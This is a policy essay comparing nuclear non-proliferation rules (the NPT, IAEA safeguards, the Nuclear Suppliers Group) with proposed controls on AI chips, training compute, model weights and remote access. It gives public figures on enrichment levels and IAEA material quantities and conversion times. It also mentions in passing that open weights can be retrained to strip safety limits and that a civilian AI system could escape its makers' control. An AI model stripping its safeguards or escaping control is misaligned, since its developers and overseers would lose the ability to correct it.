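# Unequal access: nuclear non-proliferation rules and proposed controls on frontier AI training

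## How a technology can be withheld from some states

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states while leaving those states free to use nuclear energy. Since 2022 the United States has placed related controls on the chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and officials also want to limit the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses that most states want and military or otherwise dangerous uses that rule-makers want to confine. By the time anyone writes a rule, some states (the holder states) already have the technology and others (the non-holder states) do not. Rule-makers must then decide what the holders may keep and what everyone else must give up or accept.

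Governments built nuclear weapons, but companies build most AI models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. A "holder" state in AI is therefore mostly a state whose companies have the technology, and a government that wants to withhold it must first restrain its own companies from selling it.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

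A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Two industrial processes yield them, and both also have a place in making electricity.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapon designers prefer about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, sets the boundary between low and high enrichment at 20%. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), material above that level can be used in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment.

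Reactor fuel is closer to weapon-grade uranium than those percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment there are 24, at 20% there are four, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. By this crude count, a plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed more than four-fifths of the uranium-238. To reach weapon grade, the operator feeds the product back through the same kind of machine.

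Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium forms while the reactor runs, when some uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and then undergoes two radioactive decays. Until it is separated, it sits among intensely radioactive waste products that make it hard to handle or steal. The IAEA lists mixed oxide, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, as a fuel for civilian reactors, so Klyman and Piliero go too far when they call reprocessing a step with "no peaceful purpose". But a country can run reactors without reprocessing, and suppliers rely on that fact when they ask a buyer to forgo it.

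The IAEA estimates how much nuclear material a state would need before it might be able to make one explosive device, and how long the state would take to turn that material into finished metal parts.

| Starting material | Amount for one device | Time to metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium, as in reactor fuel | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
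| Separated plutonium oxide or mixed-oxide fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |

The times assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear components, so they don't predict how long a country starting from nothing would take. But they do show what a civilian plant contributes, because a state that openly separates plutonium for fuel holds material it could turn into a weapon component in weeks rather than months. At 4% enrichment, a little under two tonnes of uranium fuel contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and a large power reactor uses roughly ten times that much fuel in a year.

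Inspection alone has never been enough to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, install seals and cameras, and take environmental samples. They aim to detect diversion early enough to deter it, though the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot offer absolute assurance. Inspectors cannot stop a state that openly turns its plant to weapons production, and the faster it does so, the less time other governments have to respond. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that a state can run its own enrichment and reprocessing, honour every obligation, and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

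### Chips, training compute, weights and remote access

Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, using thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed in practice and by how long they run.

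US export rules use a narrower measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about 750 Nvidia H100 chips total 12 million TPP. That is 16,000 per chip, or a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running those 750 chips for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed would provide about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and half as many chips would provide the same amount in 180 days. A limit on TPP restricts the size of the machine rather than what someone does with it, so a developer can comply and still exceed a limit on training compute by training for longer.

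Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control them: large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can refuse buyers, computing power is simple to measure, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. Robichaud, too, treats computing power as the likely counterpart of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the scarce input that can be controlled. He adds that outsiders who locate a server cluster may still struggle to tell whether its owner is using it for good or ill.

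That last difficulty has no close nuclear parallel. An inspector can measure enrichment, and a level far above what the declared reactor needs is a warning sign. Klyman and Piliero point out that no comparable setting separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, because a model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone make a neurotoxin. Robichaud notes that many safety researchers fear a purely civilian system escaping its makers' control as much as they fear military use.

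Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying costs almost nothing. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer releases weights openly, very little can stop their spread, and that users can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safety limits. The comparison with fissile material fails here because an owner can send weights to a hundred states and still keep them, while a state that ships plutonium to another has less of it left.

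Remote access is the use of chips or a model over a network without possessing either. Export law developed around goods that cross borders, and cloud companies had operated for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill (Congressional Record, 2026, *Remote Access Security Act*) would extend US controls to foreigners who use a network to reach a controlled item from a different location. Representative Bill Huizenga, a supporter, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

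Nuclear suppliers have generally taken the opposite view of renting. Their standard practice is to sell a country reactor fuel but keep the enrichment plant at home, so the buyer gets electricity without the ability to enrich uranium. Renting computing power is different because a customer with a big enough cluster can train a model on it, cancel the contract and keep the weights.

### Refusal, conditions and renunciation

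Suppliers can refuse to sell. This doesn't require the agreement of the state being denied the technology, but it does require every capable supplier to refuse. If one refuses and another fills the order, the first loses a customer and the state still gets the technology. Refusal therefore works fairly well for advanced chips, at least for now, because few companies can design and fabricate them or build the machines that print their finest circuits. It works badly for model weights once a single developer has published them.

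Suppliers can also attach conditions to sales. The nuclear model is Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Every party undertakes not to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. To put this into practice, a committee of exporting states began meeting in 1971 and drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export requires safeguards. Unlike a refusal, a conditional sale lets the buyer decide whether to accept the terms, and it gives the supplier continuing leverage over what happens after delivery. It also costs more to administer, because someone has to check that the buyer is complying.

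States can also renounce the technology by treaty. In the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, the states of Latin America and the Caribbean agreed not to make, acquire or test nuclear weapons. All 33 eventually signed, with Cuba the last in 1995. According to Robichaud, such nuclear-weapon-free zones appealed to governments because each could show its neighbours it was not seeking a bomb, and so spare all of them an arms race. Since no state in the region kept nuclear weapons, none had to accept a neighbour having them. Renunciation depends on continuing consent, though. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

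Governments combine these methods, and a state may renounce less than it seems to. The non-nuclear parties to the NPT give up nuclear explosives but not enrichment or reprocessing, and Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. For much of the time since 1968, suppliers have refused exports or attached conditions to them in order to restrict technology that the treaty does not forbid but that brings a state close to a weapon.

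### Where the line runs

Each of these methods requires a rule for deciding which states may have the technology. Rule-makers have used four kinds of rule, and the practical difference between them is whether an excluded state can ever qualify.

A cutoff date is the strictest criterion for excluding states, because a government that missed it can do nothing later to meet it. The NPT counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

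A technology can be controlled by a group of states that others can join only if the existing members admit them. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, agree on terms for nuclear exports, and buyers outside the group have to meet those terms without having had a say in them.

If access depends on criteria that any state could meet, an excluded state can, at least on paper, gain access by meeting them. The same group's guidelines on exporting enrichment technology take this approach, with criteria that include whether the buyer belongs to the NPT and accepts full safeguards. In practice, access depends largely on who judges whether a state has met the criteria, and on whether the drafters chose them with a particular applicant in mind.

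The bluntest method is to name countries. US chip rules rely on Country Group D:5, a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The government that keeps the list decides when to remove a state. A rule can also combine naming countries with assessing each one. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the US rule of November 2026 names five further countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but that officials will weigh the quality of each country's export controls when they judge licence applications.

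A rule creates formal inequality when its text sorts states into classes, by a date or a list of countries, and gives each class different rights or duties. The NPT is the clearest example, since Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Inequality in effect is harder to see, because the rule is the same for every state but constrains only some of them. The long-standing proposal to ban all new production of fissile material for weapons would bind every party equally, but states with large stockpiles would keep them. A worldwide cap on training compute could work the same way. If it applied only to future training runs, a country whose companies had already exceeded the cap would keep the resulting model weights, while a latecomer could not lawfully train a model on that scale.

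Formally unequal rules can be less burdensome than neutral ones. Robichaud judges that nuclear weapons have little military or political value for the vast majority of NPT members. If he is right, the treaty's open discrimination places little practical burden on many of them, however much they resent it. A neutral criterion for enrichment exports may heavily burden the one government that is determined to have an enrichment plant.

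### Five questions for each case

The cases differ in period, technology and membership, but the same five questions apply to all of them. Which states did the rule-makers exclude? Did they justify the exclusion by prior possession, a record of compliance, an alliance or the risk of diversion? What did they offer the excluded states in return, such as fuel, reactors, protection, access to chips or a promise of eventual disarmament? How did those states respond? Did the control continue to keep the technology from them?

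The last question is the hardest to answer, because a technology may fail to spread for reasons largely unrelated to the control. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, credits export controls, sanctions and security guarantees with changing governments' incentives, but he mainly credits the decision most governments made, after weighing the matter, not to build a bomb. He also counts about two dozen countries that keep some capacity to build one as a hedge. The record therefore looks good for limiting the number of nuclear arsenals but much weaker for limiting the number of states that could build one.

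Whether a state can be denied AI depends, even more than with nuclear technology, on what counts as access. Chip controls might keep every restricted chip out of a country, but its companies could still rent the same chips abroad or download a published model. When Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024, many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download.

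## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of state

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its government proposed a system that would eventually eliminate them. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, oversaw the first version. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and to leave only safer work to individual countries. The Authority would do research and run plants as well as inspect them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the planners thought that an agency confined to enforcement would not know enough to recognise a threat.

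President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made one major change, adding penalties for violators. Acheson and Lilienthal had left these out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Baruch insisted that punishment be "immediate and certain" and that no great power could veto it in the Security Council. The United States would also disarm last, guaranteeing the elimination of its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

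The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the weapons five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June. Moscow would join the control system after that, but it would not admit inspectors while the Americans alone had the bomb, according to a Russian account, Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021). Moscow also objected that the new body would decide by majority, outside the Security Council. The majority in 1946 was on the American side, as Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) points out. The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union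 and the Baruch Plan*.

Each government was asking the other to take the greater risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have given up its chance of building a bomb while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A better sequence probably would not have helped. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk quotes Gromyko as recalling, some forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949.

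### Atoms for Peace

In a 1953 speech at the United Nations, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Under the policy that followed, Atoms for Peace, countries received the technology in return for accepting inspection and limits on weapons work. The policy led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes it as also a way to reinforce US technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

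Inspection under these deals usually covered only what the supplier had shipped. A country could train its engineers on an imported reactor and then build a second plant that no inspector would visit. Hatz judges that the policy accelerated proliferation in some cases, and Robichaud links it to the enrichment and reprocessing plants that many countries were planning or building by about 1960. In early 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually acquired them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not.

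### The treaty of 1968

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in 1965 they began negotiating a treaty in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return. In a resolution that year, the UN General Assembly called for "an acceptable balance" of responsibilities between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The 1968 UN draft endorsing the finished treaty referred back to that resolution.

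Some governments did not think the treaty was balanced. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it in the General Assembly, and 21 states abstained. The IAEA's printed roll call lists France, India, Brazil and Argentina among the abstainers. France, Brazil and Argentina joined only in the 1990s, and India has refused to sign. South Africa voted in favour but did not join until 1991, and it built six nuclear weapons in the meantime.

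The treaty text, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes in full, assigns these rights and duties:

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May keep their own; may not transfer any, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them | May not receive or make any, or seek help in making them |
| Inspection (III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
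| Civilian energy (IV) | Right to develop it | Same right |
| Disarmament (VI) | Must pursue negotiations in good faith | Same duty |
| Amendments (VIII) | Each can block any amendment | Can block one only while on the IAEA's board, or as part of a majority |
| Leaving (X) | Three months' notice | Same right |

Five countries meet the 1967 cutoff in Article IX: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. To qualify, a state must have exploded a nuclear device, so possessing one is not enough. According to Robichaud, Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967. It could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its arsenal. Each of the five can block an amendment, so the other parties cannot change the date by majority vote.

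Article I does not limit what a nuclear-weapon state builds for itself. It also leaves the five free to help one another with weapon design, as long as they don't hand over the weapons. Article II, which binds the non-nuclear-weapon states, does not forbid them from helping another country build a bomb, although Article III's condition on exports still applies.

Safeguards under the treaty go much further than inspection under Atoms for Peace, because they apply to everything in a state's peaceful nuclear programme, including material it produced itself. The nuclear-weapon states are exempt, though all five have since opened some civilian plants to the IAEA voluntarily. Non-nuclear-weapon states with large civilian industries had reason to worry, since inspectors would visit their plants but not those of some competitors. The treaty requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic development.

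Article IV recognises a right to nuclear energy "without discrimination" but only "in conformity with Articles I and II". Iran reads this as a right to enrich uranium, although the text does not mention enrichment. Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in spreading civilian technology, with consideration for developing regions, but the article sets no quantities, prices or deadlines. Article V is more precise. It entitles non-nuclear-weapon states to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research and development. Engineers at the time hoped to use such explosions for excavation, but governments lost interest and the benefits were never delivered.

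Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. It obliges "each of the Parties" to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. A nuclear-weapon state could argue that it complies by negotiating in good faith, even if the talks fail. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, which said that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

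### The case for accepting the inequality

A defender of the treaty needs four claims:

1. The spread of nuclear weapons to more states endangers every state, including those that renounce them.
2. No available agreement would have disarmed the existing holders first.
3. States that renounce nuclear weapons get something worth having in return.
4. The inequality is temporary.

A government could have good reason to sign even if it expected the inequality to last, as long as it was safer in the treaty than with no treaty. To consider the treaty fair, it would also have to believe that the nuclear-weapon states intended to disarm.

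The treaty's preamble states that proliferation "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". South Africa, which now campaigns for abolition, objects that existing arsenals are dangerous too. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued in November 2026 that rising tension makes elimination more urgent, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). One can accept both points and still think a tenth arsenal would add to the danger. Each additional arsenal creates new pairs of rivals and gives neighbours a reason to arm.

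The claim that everyone gains from non-proliferation is true of most states but doubtful for the few with the strongest motive to build nuclear weapons, those that face a nuclear-armed enemy. A bomb may make such a country safer even if the spread of nuclear weapons is bad for the world. At the 2026 review conference, Iran and some other states complained that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked safeguarded Iranian facilities (Flatoff and Kimball 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Defenders of the treaty can reply that an ally's protection is a substitute for a bomb. Robichaud describes how Washington renewed its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons, while Moscow suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc. But the treaty contains no such guarantee, and a country outside both alliances had to renounce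 nuclear weapons without one.

The failure of the 1946 negotiations is good evidence that no deal to disarm the holders first was available, and by 1968 there were five arsenals to negotiate over instead of one. Critics can object that the holders themselves prevented such a deal. South Africa later dismantled its six weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance, so a state can disarm if it wants to. A defender of the treaty can reply that none of these four was in a contest like that between Washington and Moscow, in which each side feared that the other would cheat. That seems right, and a government deciding whether to sign in 1968 had to accept the holders' refusal as a fact. But the holders' own refusal to disarm is not a reason why they deserve to keep the weapons.

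Non-nuclear-weapon states receive less from the treaty than Article IV suggests. Many could already get reactors under Atoms for Peace with narrower inspections, so the treaty partly offered them what they already had, on stricter terms. The stronger case for joining is that a country that gives up a weapon it might have wanted gains neighbours that have done the same, with inspectors to check. Researchers dispute whether the treaty restrains states, but if it does, this benefit would survive even if the nuclear-weapon states broke every promise they made. Much of what non-nuclear-weapon states gain would then come from one another, and the nuclear-weapon states could hardly claim credit for it.

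### Whether the inequality is temporary

The treaty entered into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. After that, a majority of parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Non-nuclear-weapon states could therefore threaten to let it lapse, or to renew it only for as long as the nuclear-weapon states were making progress toward disarmament.

They gave up that leverage in May 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. In return they obtained a stronger review process and a set of disarmament objectives, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. The parties also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (America's Best History), but no such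 zone exists.

Parties meet every few years to review the treaty, and they normally adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010 (Gaillot, 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). They have not agreed on a substantive document since. The United States blocked the 2015 text over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia blocked the 2022 text over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

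The best evidence in the holders' favour is the fall in the number of weapons. Robichaud puts the combined American and Soviet total at 57,000 when the Cold War ended. By January 2025 all nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,241 warheads, 90% of them American or Russian, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Those two countries have therefore cut their total by about four-fifths. But both remain far from zero, and no nuclear-weapon state has become a non-nuclear-weapon state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that China's build-up is accelerating and France has announced an expansion of its nuclear programme. South Africa told the 2026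 review conference that modernising arsenals contradicts the commitment to good-faith negotiation, according to EIN Presswire's *International Relations and Cooporation participates in 11th Review Conference* (2026).

That conference ran from 27 April to 22 May in New York and also ended without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft to a decision because he saw that it lacked consensus. The most contested paragraph declared that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on faulting Iran by name. Iran refused to accept this, and it also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

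Observers disagree about how much this one dispute explains. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees the same pattern as in 2015 and 2022, a deadlock over a single regional issue. Viet denied that delegates had settled everything except one paragraph, in remarks recorded in the United Nations' *UN / NUCLEAR WEAPONS NON-PROLIFERATION*. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, also thinks the focus on Iran hides the weakness of the draft. The changes to the text support Viet and Wan. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, although they disagreed about nearly everything else. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. It lost a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, leaving a reference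 to "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks.

Even the modest requirement for nuclear-weapon states to report on their progress became weaker. Earlier drafts required them to present these reports in interactive sessions during every review cycle. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the last version required this only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary". Elbahtimy thinks this probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations. The majority did manage to keep language urging the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the test-ban treaty, despite American efforts to remove it. Even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute on the final afternoon, the resulting document would have contained no commitment to begin disarmament negotiations.

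The treaty remains in force regardless, because the parties removed its expiry date in 1995. Some diplomats and analysts take comfort from that and point out that its daily operation doesn't depend on a final document. Elbahtimy calls this "self-soothing", since a treaty also needs governments to go on accepting its authority. *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (Lennon, 2026) reports a similar warning from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, who said the holders were wrong to assume that others would keep their non-proliferation duties while the holders neglected disarmament. So far, other states have not given up those duties on any large scale. North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal, which it did in 2003. The next review conference is due in 2031.

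### A treaty with one class of state

Some non-nuclear-weapon states stopped waiting for the nuclear-weapon states to disarm and negotiated their own ban, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids every party to develop, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and no clause preserves the special status of the five nuclear-weapon states. According to the ICRC, whose Red Cross and Red Crescent movement has advocated a ban since 1948, 122 states negotiated and adopted the treaty in July 2017. In the preamble, they complain of the "slow pace of nuclear disarmament" (United Nations, 2017).

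The 1968 treaty secured the participation of the main nuclear-armed states by letting them keep their weapons. The 2017 ban treaty dropped that concession, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins gives up little it had not already renounced, unless it relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Supporters hope for a slower effect. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* acknowledges that the treaty cannot eliminate any weapons by itself, but argues that it can make them less legitimate.

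The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. The association counted 74 ratifications in September 2025, and there were 75 when the parties held their first review conference in New York, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of financial help, but postponed a trust fund for victims and for cleaning up test sites. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the meeting had influenced the nuclear powers despite their boycott. She cited a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear-test veterans and a French law that widened compensation for test victims,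 though neither measure reduces a nuclear arsenal.

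## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its rules on enrichment and reprocessing

The NPT lets a non-nuclear-weapon state buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant as long as IAEA inspectors can check it. In the mid-1970s West Germany and France were arranging to sell such plants to Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan. McGoldrick, a former US nuclear negotiator, notes in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (2011) that none of the three had a commercial reason to want one. Some of the governments seeking these plants wanted a bomb or the option of building one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as an attempt by exporters to agree on what they would refuse to sell.

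### India's test and the London meetings

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

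The committee of exporters that had drawn up the first trigger list could not deal with the problem. Its list covered material and equipment but not technology, meaning designs and know-how. France, having refused to sign the NPT, did not belong to the committee, and American officials worried that other exporters would ignore the committee's terms if France sold on looser ones.

Kissinger's advisers gave him a choice between a large, public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the meeting. French diplomats still feared that importing countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or that France would be outvoted. France agreed to join after Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus. Its agreement was especially important because Washington thought West Germany and Japan would probably stay out otherwise.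 On 23 April 1975 the three countries met the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union in London for confidential talks. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* summarised the talks for Kissinger.

News of West Germany's deal with Brazil had made the talks more urgent. Under the June 1975 agreement, Brazil was to get up to eight reactors, as well as enrichment and reprocessing plants that would let it make its own fuel and separate plutonium from the spent fuel. French companies also had contracts for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan.

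South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, cancelled its French contract in early 1976 under pressure from Washington. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, after Pakistan refused a redesign that would have stopped the plant from producing pure plutonium. By then Pakistan was building centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, from designs stolen in the Netherlands. West Germany refused to cancel the Brazilian deal, but the deal shrank. The German enrichment method never became commercially viable, and Brazil finished the first of the eight reactors only in 2000. Meanwhile, the Brazilian navy had secretly developed its own centrifuges. Of the three buyers, only South Korea ended up without a full-scale enrichment or reprocessing plant.

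The London group did little to stop these sales, because it left existing contracts to talks between the governments concerned. American pressure did more, and according to McGoldrick it also led France to announce in December 1976 that it would authorise no further sales of reprocessing plants, and West Germany to do the same in June 1977.

The suppliers finished their common guidelines in late 1975 but kept them secret. In 1976 the participants also included Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and East Germany, according to a Soviet news report summarised by the British Embassy in Moscow (*Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*, 1976). The Swedes wanted to make the group's existence public so that importing governments would be less suspicious of it. Others thought secrecy kept the group flexible, according to a British letter about the June meeting (Foreign and Commonwealth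 Office, *Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976*, 1976).

The IAEA published the guidelines in 1978, and the group then stopped meeting for more than a decade. Its members could not agree whether to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear material instead of only what it imports. British officials had known as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying industrial equipment not covered by export controls for its nuclear programme, but without a forum they needed several years to coordinate restrictions with other suppliers.

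### How the group works

A company that wants to export a nuclear item applies to its own government for a licence. The government checks the item against the trigger list, which includes nuclear material above small quantities, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and equipment specially designed for them. Unlike the 1971 committee's list, this list also covers the associated technology, except for basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

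If the item is on the list, the exporting government must get the buyer's government to promise that the buyer will not use it in a nuclear explosive, will guard it properly and will demand the same promises from anyone it passes the item on to. These terms are in the 2007 edition of the guidelines, published in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil regarding Certain Member States'* (2007). Since 1992, a non-nuclear-weapon state has also needed full-scope safeguards to buy a listed item. Even then, the exporting government should refuse if it thinks the sale would help spread nuclear weapons.

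Members added a second list in 1992, after inspectors discovered in the wake of the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had used industrial equipment not on the trigger list, much of it from German companies, to build a secret weapons programme. The new list covers dual-use items, such as certain machine tools and high-strength metals, which many factories need but which can also help to make a centrifuge or a bomb. Requiring safeguards on all these items would be impractical, so licensing officers look mainly at who the buyer is and what it intends to do with the item.

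When a member refuses a dual-use export, it sends the others a denial notification. Before any of them approves essentially the same sale, it is supposed to consult the government that refused. This makes it harder for buyers to try one supplier after another until one agrees. The second government can still approve the sale after consulting. A denial stays active for two years, according to Hibbs's *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011).

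Any change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent, a legacy of the promise to France. Unanimity was easier to reach with seven members than with the 48 the group had by 2016. The guidelines are not a treaty and take legal effect in a member country only when it writes them into its own export law. In 2021, for example, the US nuclear regulator amended its list of reprocessing components to match the group's (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revisions to Reprocessing Plant Components for Export* (2021)).

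If a member interprets the rules loosely, the others can do little except complain. In 2001 Russia cited a safety exception to justify exporting 57 tons of fuel to India's Tarapur plant. According to Viski's *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2012), other members had understood the exception to cover only an imminent radiological disaster, but they could not stop the shipment.

### From restraint to a proposed ban

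Under the 1978 guidelines, suppliers were supposed to "exercise restraint" when exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to encourage buyers to accept a jointly owned plant instead of a national one. A buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

Nobody defined restraint, so a government that refused every buyer and one that sold to a single carefully chosen buyer could both claim to be exercising it. In practice members mostly refused, and Hibbs reports that the few transfers they approved went mainly to states that already had the technology. Viski found no case since the group formed of a country gaining its first enrichment or reprocessing capability by openly importing it from a supplier.

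Russia nearly spoiled that record in 1995, when its atomic energy minister secretly agreed to provide Iran with a centrifuge plant. Russia had been a member since the group's founding, as the Soviet Union, but the guidelines did not prevent the deal. The United States found out and pressed Russia, which agreed to limit its cooperation to the Bushehr reactor project, though McGoldrick notes that Russian organisations kept helping Iranian research centres with sensitive technology. The good record is also partly due to low demand, since a country with a handful of reactors has little economic reason to enrich its own uranium when it can buy fuel more cheaply.

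States that badly wanted the technology evaded the suppliers' controls by buying dual-use parts, using false paperwork, hiring foreign specialists or dealing with smugglers. The most successful smuggler was A.Q. Khan, who ran a laboratory in Pakistan's weapons programme and whose network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

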